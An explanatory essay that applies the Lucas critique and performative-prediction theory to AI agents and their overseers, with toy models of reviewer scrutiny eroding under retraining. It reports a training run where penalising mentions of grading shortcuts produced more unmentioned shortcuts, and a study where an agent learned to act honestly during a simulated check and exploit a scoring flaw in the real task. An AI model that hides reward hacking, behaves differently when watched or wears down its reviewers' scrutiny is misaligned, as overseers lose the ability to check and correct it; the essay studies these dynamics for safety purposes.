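A coding agent might find a similar pattern in its approval records. Suppose it marks one request in twenty as urgent, and reviewers approve those requests faster because they usually are urgent. An agent that assumes this behavior is fixed will mark every request as urgent. Reviewers will soon learn to ignore the label, and the advantage will disappear.

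### The agent in the policymaker's place

In Lucas's argument, the policymaker is whoever uses a fitted model to choose a new policy, and the public is whoever the model describes. So when a naive agent plans, it is in the policymaker's place and the overseer is in the public's, even though the overseer has the authority.

The Lucas critique fits overseers imperfectly. Lucas's public changes its behaviour because it looks ahead and chooses well, whereas the evidence on overseers points at least as much to fatigue and habit, which can change decisions without any new expectation. A forecast that holds the overseer's rule fixed fails in either case, but the reason for the change affects its direction. The calculating reviewer in the opening example reads less when the agent becomes safer, while a tired reviewer reads less when the agent becomes busier.

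The overseer also has more power than any member of Lucas's public. Unlike a single household, which cannot change a government's tax policy, a single developer can stop an agent or rewrite its permissions, and may do so to influence what the agent does next. A response function that includes only reactions to the agent's policy omits these attempts to influence the agent.

Lucas thought economists had some hope of using past data to predict how people would respond to a new policy only if the government announced it as a rule that people discussed and understood. When a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people discover the change gradually and their response is hard to forecast. He concluded that policymakers must take citizens into their confidence if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. By the same reasoning, a company should find it easier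 to predict how users will respond to a new version of its agent if it tells them what has changed in the agent's behavior, rather than leaving them to find out.

Overseers can also wrongly treat a model's behavior as fixed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who assumed that the model would keep disclosing shortcuts at the old rate would have wrongly concluded that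 they had become much rarer. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably explains the drop in mentions. That comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts.

### The forecast error in the small model

In the small model, the agent's payoff is 2a − a²/2 − s·a. Suppose the agent has been very cautious, with boldness a near 0. Scrutiny s has then been close to 1 whatever the value of k, so the agent learns s = 1. If it treats this as fixed, it forecasts a payoff of a − a²/2, which is highest at a = 1, where it equals 0.5.

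The agent moves to a = 1, and the overseer adapts. If k = 0.5, scrutiny rises to 1.5 and the payoff is 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the agent gets none of the gain it expected. If k = −0.4, scrutiny falls to 0.6 and the payoff is 0.9, nearly double the forecast. In general, the actual payoff equals the forecast minus k·a², as long as scrutiny stays above zero.

| Boldness a | Forecast payoff (s = 1) | Actual payoff, k = 0.5 | Actual payoff, k = −0.4 |
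|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.900 |

The error grows with the square of a, so small policy changes are fairly safe to forecast. With k = 0.5, the error is about 5% of the forecast at a = 0.1, a third of it at a = 0.5, and as large as the forecast itself at a = 1.

The agent gets little warning from its own records. As a goes from 0 to 0.1, scrutiny rises only from 1 to 1.05 when k = 0.5, and ordinary variation in a reviewer's mood could hide a change of that size. The agent's predictions of scrutiny would have been accurate every day until it changed its policy. It also cannot protect itself with a safety margin in one direction unless it knows the sign of k, which the evidence on real overseers does not settle. And when k is negative, only the agent benefits from the unexpected gain.

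### Small changes and slow responses

Economists have found several limits to the critique. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, argued that people will not revise their view of how policy works if a government departs only slightly from its usual conduct, within the range they are used to. Forecasts that hold θ fixed can then be good enough.

According to more recent work, this defence is weak when a policy relies on a run of surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study policies that work by repeatedly surprising the public, and accept fixed-response forecasts for modest changes over short horizons. But in their application to US interest rates in 2006–2007, the recommended path needed large surprises in several consecutive periods, so it was hard to believe that the public would keep being surprised. Wang (2026),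 in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, adds that a run of surprises in the same direction is especially likely to change people's beliefs, because it suggests that the policy itself has changed.

An agent that occasionally takes a slightly bolder step may likewise leave its overseer's opinion of it unchanged. But this defence is about beliefs, and fatigue can build up even if the overseer notices nothing new. An agent that sends 10% more prompts might seem the same to its developer and still leave them more tired each afternoon. A naive agent searching for its best policy also has no reason to keep its changes modest. In the small model it goes straight from 0 to 1. It could instead take small steps and re-estimate scrutiny after each one, but where that process would end is a separate question.

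Lucas anticipated the related defence that people change their behaviour slowly enough for a fixed θ to work for a few quarters. He replied that some responses are immediate. For example, if the government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income. The harm from slow responses is still a result of the policy, even if it comes after the forecast period ends. According to Lucas, the Phillips curves of the time roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening of the trade-off that followed. Similarly, a company that judges a new agent by its first week would miss any habits its users form by the tenth week.

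### Predicting responses without a full structural model

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that economists can sometimes avoid the critique without a full structural model. The key condition is that a policy rule affects people's behavior only through the path they expect policy to take. A new rule then has the same effect as a set of surprises and announcements that lead people to expect the same path. If the economy responds in proportion to such news, economists can measure the responses under the old rule and add them up, without knowing why people respond as they do.

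Wang studies a simpler version that uses only surprises and is easy to apply to an overseer. Suppose earlier experiments show that a surprise increase of 1 in the agent's boldness leaves boldness 1 higher that week and 0.5 higher the next, and raises scrutiny by 0.3 in the first week and 0.2 in the second. To predict scrutiny if boldness is 0.2 higher for two weeks, an analyst combines a surprise of 0.2 in the first week with one of 0.1 in the second. The second surprise is smaller because half of the first persists. Scrutiny is then 0.06 higher in the first week (0.3 × 0.2) and 0.07 higher in the second (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2). Wang proves that all linear models give the same answer if they share the same measured responses and the intervention leaves people's decision rules unchanged, so the analyst does not have to choose between rival theories of the overseer within that class.

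Companies that build agents could give randomly chosen teams a temporarily bolder version, which would let them measure such responses more easily than central banks can. The other conditions are harder to meet. An overseer who relaxes after a success and becomes alert after a visible failure does not respond in proportion. A developer who hears that the new version was trained differently may respond to that news before the agent has done anything bold, which violates the condition that only the expected path matters.

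### When the structural model is wrong

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas treated a difficult measurement problem as an impossible one. In their simple model, next period's inflation is A times current inflation plus B times the interest rate, and the central bank sets the interest rate at F times current inflation. Inflation is therefore multiplied by A + B·F each period, and this multiple changes whenever the central bank changes F. Separating A from B is hard because policy and inflation affect each other, but economists can do it if they find suitable outside sources of variation. Chatelain and Ralf add that a detailed model of households' decisions does not remove the difficulty, because those decisions also respond to the variables they affect.

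Part of this criticism does not apply to Lucas. Chatelain and Ralf read him as denying that evidence could ever support a policy that responds to the state of the economy. In the sentence they quote, Lucas was contrasting policy rules with an authority's discretionary decisions, and those rules could respond to the economy. He also thought forecasting with θ(λ) was workable, though more demanding. The criticism applies better to economists who later used his argument as a reason to give up on measurement.

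Chatelain and Ralf also report that several econometricians tested whether key equations had shifted and found little change from 1960 until 1979 or 1982. This is weaker evidence against the critique than it seems, because an equation can stay stable when changes within it cancel out. For example, inflation persists at a rate of 0.7 with A = 0.9, B = −0.2 and F = 1, and also with A = 1, B = −0.2 and F = 1.5. A reviewer's catch rate could likewise stay steady if the reviewer reads less while the agent's mistakes become easier to spot. A later agent with subtler mistakes would then expose how little the reviewer had been reading.

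An agent with a structural model can do worse than a naive one if it gets the sign of k wrong. If it believes that k = −0.4 when k is really 0.5, it forecasts a payoff of 0.9 at a = 1 and gets 0, so its error is almost twice the naive agent's. In monetary economics, similarly, estimates from statistical models have often implied that raising interest rates increases inflation. Chatelain and Ralf attribute this to the difficulty of separating the effect of policy on inflation from the response of policy to inflation. A central bank that believed the estimates would cut rates when inflation rose, which would prolong the inflation.

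Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: Note*, applied the critique to the policymaker's own choice. Lucas's economist treats λ as a number that the government can set freely, and compares people's decision rules under different values. But people who look ahead know that governments change their policies, so they will already have allowed for a possible change. A government that chooses its policy in response to the economy also makes λ endogenous. Treating λ as coming from outside the system therefore repeats the kind of mistake that Lucas found in the treatment of θ.

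The same is true of an agent and its overseer. Developers know that companies update their agents, and some may already be on guard against the next version. The agent's choice also depends on the overseer, since even a naive agent sets a = 2 − s. A response function estimated from updates that surprised overseers may therefore be wrong about one they expected, though a forecast that holds s fixed is still unjustified.

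### A benchmark for learned world models

An AI agent might plan with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how its environment will change, rather than an explicit table of approval rates. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) restates the Lucas critique for such networks. Suppose a policy chooses actions, and a fixed mechanism determines the next state of the environment from the current state and the action. A network that has learned this mechanism, with the action as a separate input, can predict the effect of a new policy from the new actions. If the network has learned only how one state follows another under the old policy, its predictions will be wrong wherever the new policy acts differently. Xu adds that including the action as an input is not enough when people look ahead, because the mechanism then depends on the future policy they expect. The analyst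 also has to work out how their decisions will change.

Xu tested learned models in eight simulated economies, where households and firms make decisions based partly on what they expect to happen. Researchers can change the policy rule in a simulated economy and observe what happens. Xu trained five kinds of model, from a linear regression to transformers (the type of network behind large language models), to predict the next period from the current one and the incoming shocks. All the training data came from a single policy rule. Under that same rule, the models' errors ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08, adjusted for how much each variable normally moves.

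Some rule changes made the errors far larger. In the simplest economy, a new rule for government spending raised them to between 0.69 for the linear regression and 2.91 for the standard transformer. In three other economies, where the changes were to unemployment benefits, a carbon tax and the cost of starting a firm, errors ranged from 3.3 to 18.9. Xu then trained the same kinds of predictor on the same amount of data, but drew the data from a wide range of rules and shocks. Errors in the simplest economy fell to between 0.02 and 0.30, and errors in the other three fell by factors of roughly 10 to 670.

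The wider training data covered the region containing the test rules, so the improvement shows that relevant experience helps, not that the system can extrapolate. Xu also did not try wide data from a source other than an economic model, which would have shown whether the improvement depends on the economic structure or only on the variety of the data. As Xu acknowledges, data from a structural model are only as good as the model, and researchers cannot use real data to check the model in situations that have never occurred.

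In the remaining four economies, errors after the change of rule were much smaller, between 0.09 and 0.28, and wider training sometimes increased them. For three of these economies, Xu attributes this to the new rule narrowing the range of states the economy visited, which kept those states close to the training data. This makes the benchmark weaker evidence for the Lucas critique than it first appears. Forward-looking households and firms change their decisions in these economies too, yet the predictors lost comparatively little accuracy. The largest errors therefore seem to come mainly from unfamiliar states, and less from people behaving differently in familiar ones.

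The benchmark contains no overseers, so applying its results to them is an analogy. A model of a reviewer trained only on a cautious agent's logs is probably least reliable in situations that a bolder agent would create but the logs don't contain, such as new kinds of request or much longer sessions. It could also fail on familiar requests if the reviewer has changed. This second kind of error can be just as serious, as in the opening example, where the reviewer stopped reading.

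## Retraining an agent against an overseer who responds

When a naive agent changes its policy and the overseer adapts, the agent's forecast of scrutiny is wrong. Developers usually respond by retraining. They record how overseers treat the new version, fit a new model of oversight to those records, and train the next version against it. If the new model also treats oversight as fixed, the next version will change the overseer's behavior again and make the records outdated. This loop may go on indefinitely, or it may settle, and the result may still be bad if it does.

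Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such loops for predictive models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers onto a road until it jams. An agent's forecast of its overseer can fail in either direction, depending on the sign of k.

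### The distribution map

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the deployed model. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of data after people respond to the model, and they call D the distribution map. For an overseen agent, θ would be the policy, the data would be the overseer's decisions, and the distribution map would be the overseer's response function. In the small model, θ is boldness a, and D(a) is a single value, scrutiny of 1 + k·a.

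Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty, that model θ receives on a piece of data z. The performative risk of the model is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, because the choice of model affects both the loss on given data and which data turn up. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, assuming those data would stay the same if the model changed. Retraining replaces the current model θ(t) with

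θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ(t)),

so a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

In the small model, the loss is the agent's payoff with its sign reversed. A naive agent sets a = 2 − s, so each round of retraining gives

new a = 1 − k·(old a), and never below 0 or above 2.

The stable level of boldness solves a = 1 − k·a, so it is a = 1/(1 + k). Substituting the response function into the payoff before maximising gives a − (1/2 + k)·a². If k is positive, this payoff peaks at a = 1/(1 + 2k), so the optimum is below the stable level.

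Applying this theory to overseers is an inference, because its theorems concern predictive models. They carry over only if the overseer has a distribution map, meaning that the same policy always ends up producing the same pattern of decisions. Covering an agent that acts over many steps also requires extending the theory to multi-step decision problems. Even predictive models have little direct evidence behind the theory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and found that most experiments take a real but static data set and add an invented rule for how people respond. The researchers knew of no work that had recorded a real distribution map by deploying one model after another.

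### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's response is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss. The condition uses three numbers. Sensitivity, ε, measures the strength of the response: if two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε·d apart. (The distance between two distributions is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other.) Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss rises as θ increases, so a large γ means a sharply curved loss. Smoothness, β, is the most that this slope can change when the data change by one unit. Retraining converges from any starting point if

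ε < γ/β.

The proof compares what one round of retraining does to two different policies.

1. Suppose the policies are a distance d apart. If each is deployed, the conditions they create are at most ε·d apart.
2. This difference in conditions changes the slope of the loss by at most β·ε·d.
3. Retraining moves each policy to the point where its slope is zero. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of movement, so a move of at most β·ε·d/γ cancels the change.
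4. The two retrained policies are therefore at most (εβ/γ)·d apart.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and each round of retraining brings the two policies closer together. Likewise, each change in a single agent's policy is at most εβ/γ times the previous one, so the changes shrink toward zero and the policy approaches a stable point. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would bring them closer together, yet it leaves stable points unchanged.

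In the small model, the slope of the loss is a + s − 2. It rises by 1 for each unit of boldness and by 1 for each unit of scrutiny, so γ = β = 1. Scrutiny moves by |k| for each unit of boldness, so ε = |k|. Retraining therefore converges whenever k is between −1 and 1.

Whether retraining converges depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on how strongly the overseer responds. Suppose the payoff had no a²/2 term and boldness could go up to 3. A naive agent would then choose 3 whenever scrutiny was below 2, and 0 whenever it was above. With k = 0.5, boldness of 3 raises scrutiny to 2.5, so the agent drops to 0, scrutiny returns to 1, and the agent goes back to 3. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining fails to converge however small ε is. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover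 the training of actual agents.

### Watchful, complacent and overreacting overseers

The table follows a naive agent that starts with no boldness and retrains after the overseer has fully adapted to each version.

| Round | Boldness, k = 0.5 | Scrutiny | Boldness, k = −0.4 | Scrutiny | Boldness, k = 1.2 | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.2 |
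| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.56 | 0.376 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Settles at | 2/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | never | never |

With k = 0.5, the agent's boldness rises too high, falls too low, and settles at 2/3, where its payoff is 0.222. At a boldness of 0.5, its payoff would be 0.25. The agent stays too bold because, when it considers cutting back, it counts the risky work it would lose but ignores that the overseer would then relax. The overseer also ends up with more risky work to check than is best even for the agent.

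With k = −0.4, retraining weakens oversight. Lower scrutiny makes bolder behaviour more rewarding, and bolder behaviour lowers scrutiny further, until scrutiny has fallen from 1 to 1/3. The agent never aimed to lower scrutiny and took its current level as given at every step. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish a model's gains from learning, which is doing better under present conditions, from its gains from steering, which is changing those conditions. A boldness of 5/3 would give a payoff of 0.278 if scrutiny had stayed at 1, but gives 1.389 at the lower scrutiny. Four-fifths of the agent's final payoff therefore comes from the fall in scrutiny, although its training objective rewarded only learning.

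A stronger tendency to complacency removes scrutiny altogether. If k is −0.6, boldness rises from 0 to 1, 1.6, 1.96 and then 2, where scrutiny is zero. In the small model, retraining ends there for any k of −0.5 or below, including values below −1, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem uses only the size of k, so it does not distinguish a watchful overseer from a complacent one, but a strong response leads to cycles if k is positive and to no oversight if k is negative.

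With k = 1.2, the overseer overreacts and the agent alternates between 1 (bold) and 0 (nothing risky). Each version is well fitted to the oversight that its predecessor faced. After a quiet period the overseer checks little, so the next version is bold. The overseer then checks more, the following version attempts nothing risky, and the overseer goes back to checking little. The bold version earns −0.7 once the overseer has responded to it, while the cautious version earns nothing and does none of the useful work that involves some risk. A stable level exists at about 0.45, but retraining never reaches it from this starting point.

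Taking smaller steps stops the cycle but doesn't prevent the erosion of scrutiny. If the agent moves only a quarter of the way towards its naive best choice each time, then with k = 1.2 its boldness goes 0, 0.25, 0.36, 0.41 and settles at 0.45. With k = −0.4, its boldness still ends at 5/3 with scrutiny of 1/3, but more slowly. A company that releases cautious updates and watches its users after each one could therefore still wear down their oversight, and no single release would show a large change.

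An overseer may also respond differently to different kinds of action. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when the strength of the response varies from case to case, retraining rescales the model's output by a different amount in each. Suppose an agent can delete files or run routine commands, both equally worthwhile at first, and the overseer's k is 0.5 for deletions and −0.4 for routine commands. If the two kinds of work have separate payoffs and separate scrutiny, retraining leads to 2/3 of a unit of risky deletion and 5/3 units of risky routine work. The agent then takes two and a half times as much risk in the routine work, which people have stopped checking. Developers report checking deletions more closely than other requests, which makes this kind of drift plausible, but nobody has measured it.

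### Why the records agree with the agent

At a stable point, everything the agent observes fits its model of the overseer. With k = 0.5, it expects scrutiny of 4/3 and observes 4/3. Its best choice at that level is 2/3, which it is already choosing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

A brief experiment would mislead the agent further. Suppose it tries a boldness of 0.5 for one day. The overseer has not had time to adapt, so scrutiny is still 4/3 and the payoff is 0.208, less than the usual 0.222. The agent concludes that caution lowers its payoff. If it had stayed at 0.5 until the overseer reduced scrutiny, its payoff would have risen to 0.25.

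Stability is much easier to check than optimality. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, a developer can check stability using only the data from one deployed model, by retraining on them and seeing whether the model changes. Showing that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative under the conditions that each alternative would create. If retraining no longer changes a company's agent, this shows only that the agent fits how overseers behave towards the current version. The company could mistake it for evidence that the agent has learned how overseers behave in general.

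### Stable, optimal and safe

Neither stability nor optimality makes the agent safe, because both are defined by the agent's own payoff, which ignores harm to others. The erosion case is stable, yet the agent takes on more risky work than it first planned and the overseer checks each unit a third as much. An informed agent facing the same overseer would take on even more risky work, since it would count the drop in scrutiny as a gain.

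Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak. They are at most 2·L·ε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the small model, L is the highest boldness allowed, since each unit of scrutiny raises the agent's loss by a. If boldness can range from 0 to 1 and k = 0.5, the bound is 1, which covers the whole range, while the actual gap is 1/6. The bound is therefore of little use here. Even when a stable model is close to the agent's optimum, that is only reassuring if the optimum is acceptable to everyone else.

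Stable models can also be far from optimal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier results in which a stable solution maximizes performative risk. Farina and Perdomo consider it an open problem to find natural conditions under which stable points are also optimal.

### Strong and abrupt responses

When the response is strong, finding a stable point may be hard for any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that retraining converges quickly when ε is below γ/β. Just above that threshold, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The hard cases include problems with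 a linear response and a quadratic loss of the same form as the small model's. The small model is easy to solve because it has only one dimension, so 1/(1 + k) gives the stable point directly. An agent's policy depends on a great many numbers, and a similar formula may not exist for it.

Abrupt responses by the overseer cause a different problem, since there may be no stable point. Overseers often follow thresholds, such as Claude Code's limit on blocked actions. Suppose scrutiny is 1 when the agent's boldness is below 0.6 and 2 otherwise. A naive agent facing scrutiny of 1 chooses a boldness of 1, which raises scrutiny to 2. It then chooses a boldness of 0, which lowers scrutiny back to 1. No level of boldness is the best response to the scrutiny it produces, so the agent alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

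Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by changing what counts as a solution. They allow a mixture of models, and call it stable if no single fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. They prove that any "no-regret" learner produces such a mixture. A no-regret learner has an average loss that, over a long enough run, comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The result needs no assumption about how people respond, and a version of it holds even when the response depends on every model deployed so far.

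One such learner retrains on its whole history instead of only the latest data, so it responds to the average scrutiny it has seen. In the small model with k = 1.2, its boldness goes 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.448 and settles near 0.45, so the cycle disappears. Against the overseer with a threshold, its boldness hovers around 0.6 and triggers strict scrutiny in about 40% of rounds. This makes average scrutiny 1.4, and the best fixed response to 1.4 is 0.6.

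This agent earns about 0.18 per round. If it stayed just below 0.6, it would never trigger the jump and would earn about 0.42. The guarantee allows this loss because it compares the agent with alternatives that face the same recorded scrutiny, which is what the naive agent assumes. This comparison is also why the guarantee can hold for every possible overseer. Farina and Perdomo see their result as explaining why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. For oversight this is only partly reassuring, because with k = −0.4 an agent that trains on its whole history still drives scrutiny down towards 1/3 without any visible instability.

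Hardt proposes penalising large outputs during training as another way to handle a strong response. Machine learning engineers usually add such penalties to help a model do well on new data, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on its own data. In the small model, a penalty of δ·a²/2 changes the naive choice to a = (2 − s)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever |k| is below 1 + δ. With k = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, boldness goes from 0 to 0.67, then 0.13, then 0.56, and eventually settles at 0.37.

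Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may destroy the equilibria that mattered. The penalised agent does settle away from 0.45, its stable level without the penalty. In this case the change helps, because the true optimum is 0.29 and the agent earns more than it would at 0.45. The same penalty also protects a complacent overseer. With k = −0.4, the agent settles at a boldness of 0.91 and scrutiny stays at 0.64, nearly twice as high as before. However, the agent does less of everything the penalty covers, including useful work.

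### Overseers who remember

The original theory assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. Overseers' fatigue and trust accumulate, so their reactions also depend on earlier models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that people in settings such as lending may take years to adapt fully to a new model, and that a model trained for the final state will spend those years in conditions it does not suit.

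Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution as a function of both the current model and the previous distribution. They define a stable pair as a model and a distribution such that the model is best for the distribution and the distribution no longer changes while the model stays in place. Retraining converges to such a pair if

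ε·(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where ε now limits how strongly the next distribution depends on the model and also how strongly it depends on the previous distribution. When β = γ, as in the small model, ε has to be below 1/2, not merely below 1. Brown and colleagues show that retraining can fail above this limit. In their example, each outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the current prediction. Each change in the prediction is then 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.6, the changes grow by a fifth each round, whereas without the memory term they would shrink by two-fifths.

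A similar change to the small model makes a complacent overseer much more vulnerable. Suppose that half of any fall in scrutiny below its starting level of 1 carries over into the next round, and that the agent's current boldness lowers scrutiny by a further 0.4·a. The first round is the same as without the carryover: scrutiny falls to 0.6 and the agent's boldness rises to 1.4. Scrutiny then falls to 0.24 instead of 0.44. In the third round it reaches zero and stays there, whereas without the carryover it would have settled at 1/3. A developer who measured the overseer's response only in the first round could not tell the two cases apart.

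Memory has the opposite effect on an overseer who overreacts. If k = 1.2 and half of any rise in scrutiny carries over, boldness goes 0, 1, 0, 0.4, 0.22 and settles at about 0.29. The overseer stays somewhat suspicious after the agent has retreated, so the next version is less bold than it would otherwise be, and the cycle of leniency and clampdown dies out. Memory therefore steadies the loop when suspicion carries over, but speeds up the erosion when fatigue does.

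Developers could wait for overseers to finish adapting before they retrain. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 18,357 credit records, in which three groups of borrowers each adjusted to a different one of the lender's three most recent models. Waiting for all three groups to catch up reduced the number of retrainings needed, unless borrowers responded very strongly, but it took longer overall. The lender's model also became accurate well before it stopped changing. Similarly, an agent's high accuracy on last month's approvals would be poor evidence that it and its overseers had finished adjusting to each other. Waiting gives developers a more accurate measure of how overseers respond, but it does not prevent scrutiny from eroding. In the example with lasting fatigue, an agent retrained only after its overseers adapt still ends up with no scrutiny.

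Brown and colleagues advise treating such theorems as conditional statements, because an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. Simple retraining is a sensible method if people's responses are not too sensitive. That condition is hard to establish for an overseer who may be tired, newly suspicious or about to change jobs.

### What a few rounds can reveal

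If the overseer's response is linear and does not change over time, a developer can measure it from two rounds of retraining. Hardt divides the second change in the model by the first. With k = 0.5, boldness rises by 1 and then falls by 0.5, so the ratio is −0.5, which is −k. The developer can then calculate the stable level without further retraining.

The method fails if the response changes between releases. Suppose k alternates between 0.5 and −0.4 from one release to the next, perhaps because overseers become more cautious after a visible failure and relax after a quiet release. Boldness ends up alternating between about 0.42 and 1.17, although neither value of k would cause a lasting cycle by itself. The ratio of successive changes is then −1, so the developer would wrongly conclude that k is 1. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining if every response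 in the sequence is weak enough, but boldness may never settle at a single level.

When each round of retraining uses limited data, errors from all the earlier rounds add to the uncertainty in the latest model, as Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) show in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*. The people in the sample may also respond differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study models that influence the people they learn from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, a model's predictions come true in the sample but not in the population.

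A pilot programme could produce this outcome. Suppose a company retrains its agent on one friendly team whose k is −0.4, until boldness settles at 5/3 and the agent earns 1.389. It then releases the agent to users whose k is 0.5. Once they have adapted, scrutiny is 1.83 instead of 1/3, and the agent's payoff is −1.11. The pilot records were accurate and the agent had stopped changing, but even after a long pilot it had learned only about a team that its own boldness had made complacent.

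## Reinforcement learning when oversight depends on the policy

In the small model the agent makes one choice and receives one payoff, but a coding agent makes hundreds of choices in a session, and each affects the choices it faces later. The usual model for such tasks is a Markov decision process, in which a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward rule R(s, a) gives the payoff for that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

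In a standard Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend on the current state and action, so the policy affects them only through the actions it selects. Many learning algorithms rely on this assumption when they estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and choose actions by comparing the estimates. An overseer can break the assumption by replacing the agent's actions, by changing their consequences once a new version of the agent is in use, or by reacting to a prediction of what the agent would do.

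### When the overseer replaces an action

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the action the agent chooses always takes effect. The modified-action Markov decision process of Langlois and Everitt adds a rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this rule can depend on the whole policy, it covers an overseer who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it continue, as well as one who blocks deletions.

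Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, updates its estimate for the action that took effect. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

reward + γ · (the highest Q in the next state).

Suppose the agent chooses to delete a folder and the overseer substitutes "stop". The poor result lowers the estimated value of stopping, while the estimate for deleting still comes only from deletions that went through. Q-learning also values the next state as if the agent will be free to take the best action there. It therefore converges to the policy that would be best with no overseer, provided every action keeps taking effect in every state often enough for the agent to learn its value.

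Sarsa is similar to Q-learning but uses the Q-value of the next action instead of the highest Q-value. Because an overseer may replace that action, Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent's policy selects, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes effect, so its Q-values account for replacements in later steps, but it still chooses its current action as if the overseer won't replace it.

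Whole-policy search methods, such as evolution strategies, try complete policies, record the total reward of each and keep the variations that score best. They do not estimate the value of single actions. Anything the overseer does in response to a policy affects that policy's total reward, so the search accounts for the response without a model of the overseer.

These differences determine which algorithms give the agent a control incentive, meaning that its objective gives it a reason to influence some part of the world. An agent might gain by reaching states where the overseer's replacements of its actions reduce its reward less, or by having a policy that triggers fewer replacements. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give the agent neither incentive, empirical Sarsa gives it only the incentive to reach such states, and whole-policy search gives it both.

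Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. In one example, the overseer steps in only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. As long as the agent sometimes chooses differently, that action looks best, so the agent should always choose it. Once it always does, the overseer steps in and the action looks worse than an alternative.

### Four algorithms and a simulated check

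Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Before the agent acts for real, the overseer runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

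Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and were repeatedly stopped. Because the agents still took random actions a tenth of the time, the simulated check passed about once in fifteen tries. The exploit could then go through and earn 3, which kept the estimated value of exploiting high, while the −3 lowered the estimate for aborting. Empirical Sarsa's estimates accounted for the overseer stopping it in the real task, so it chose the simulation and exploited that for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completed the task honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

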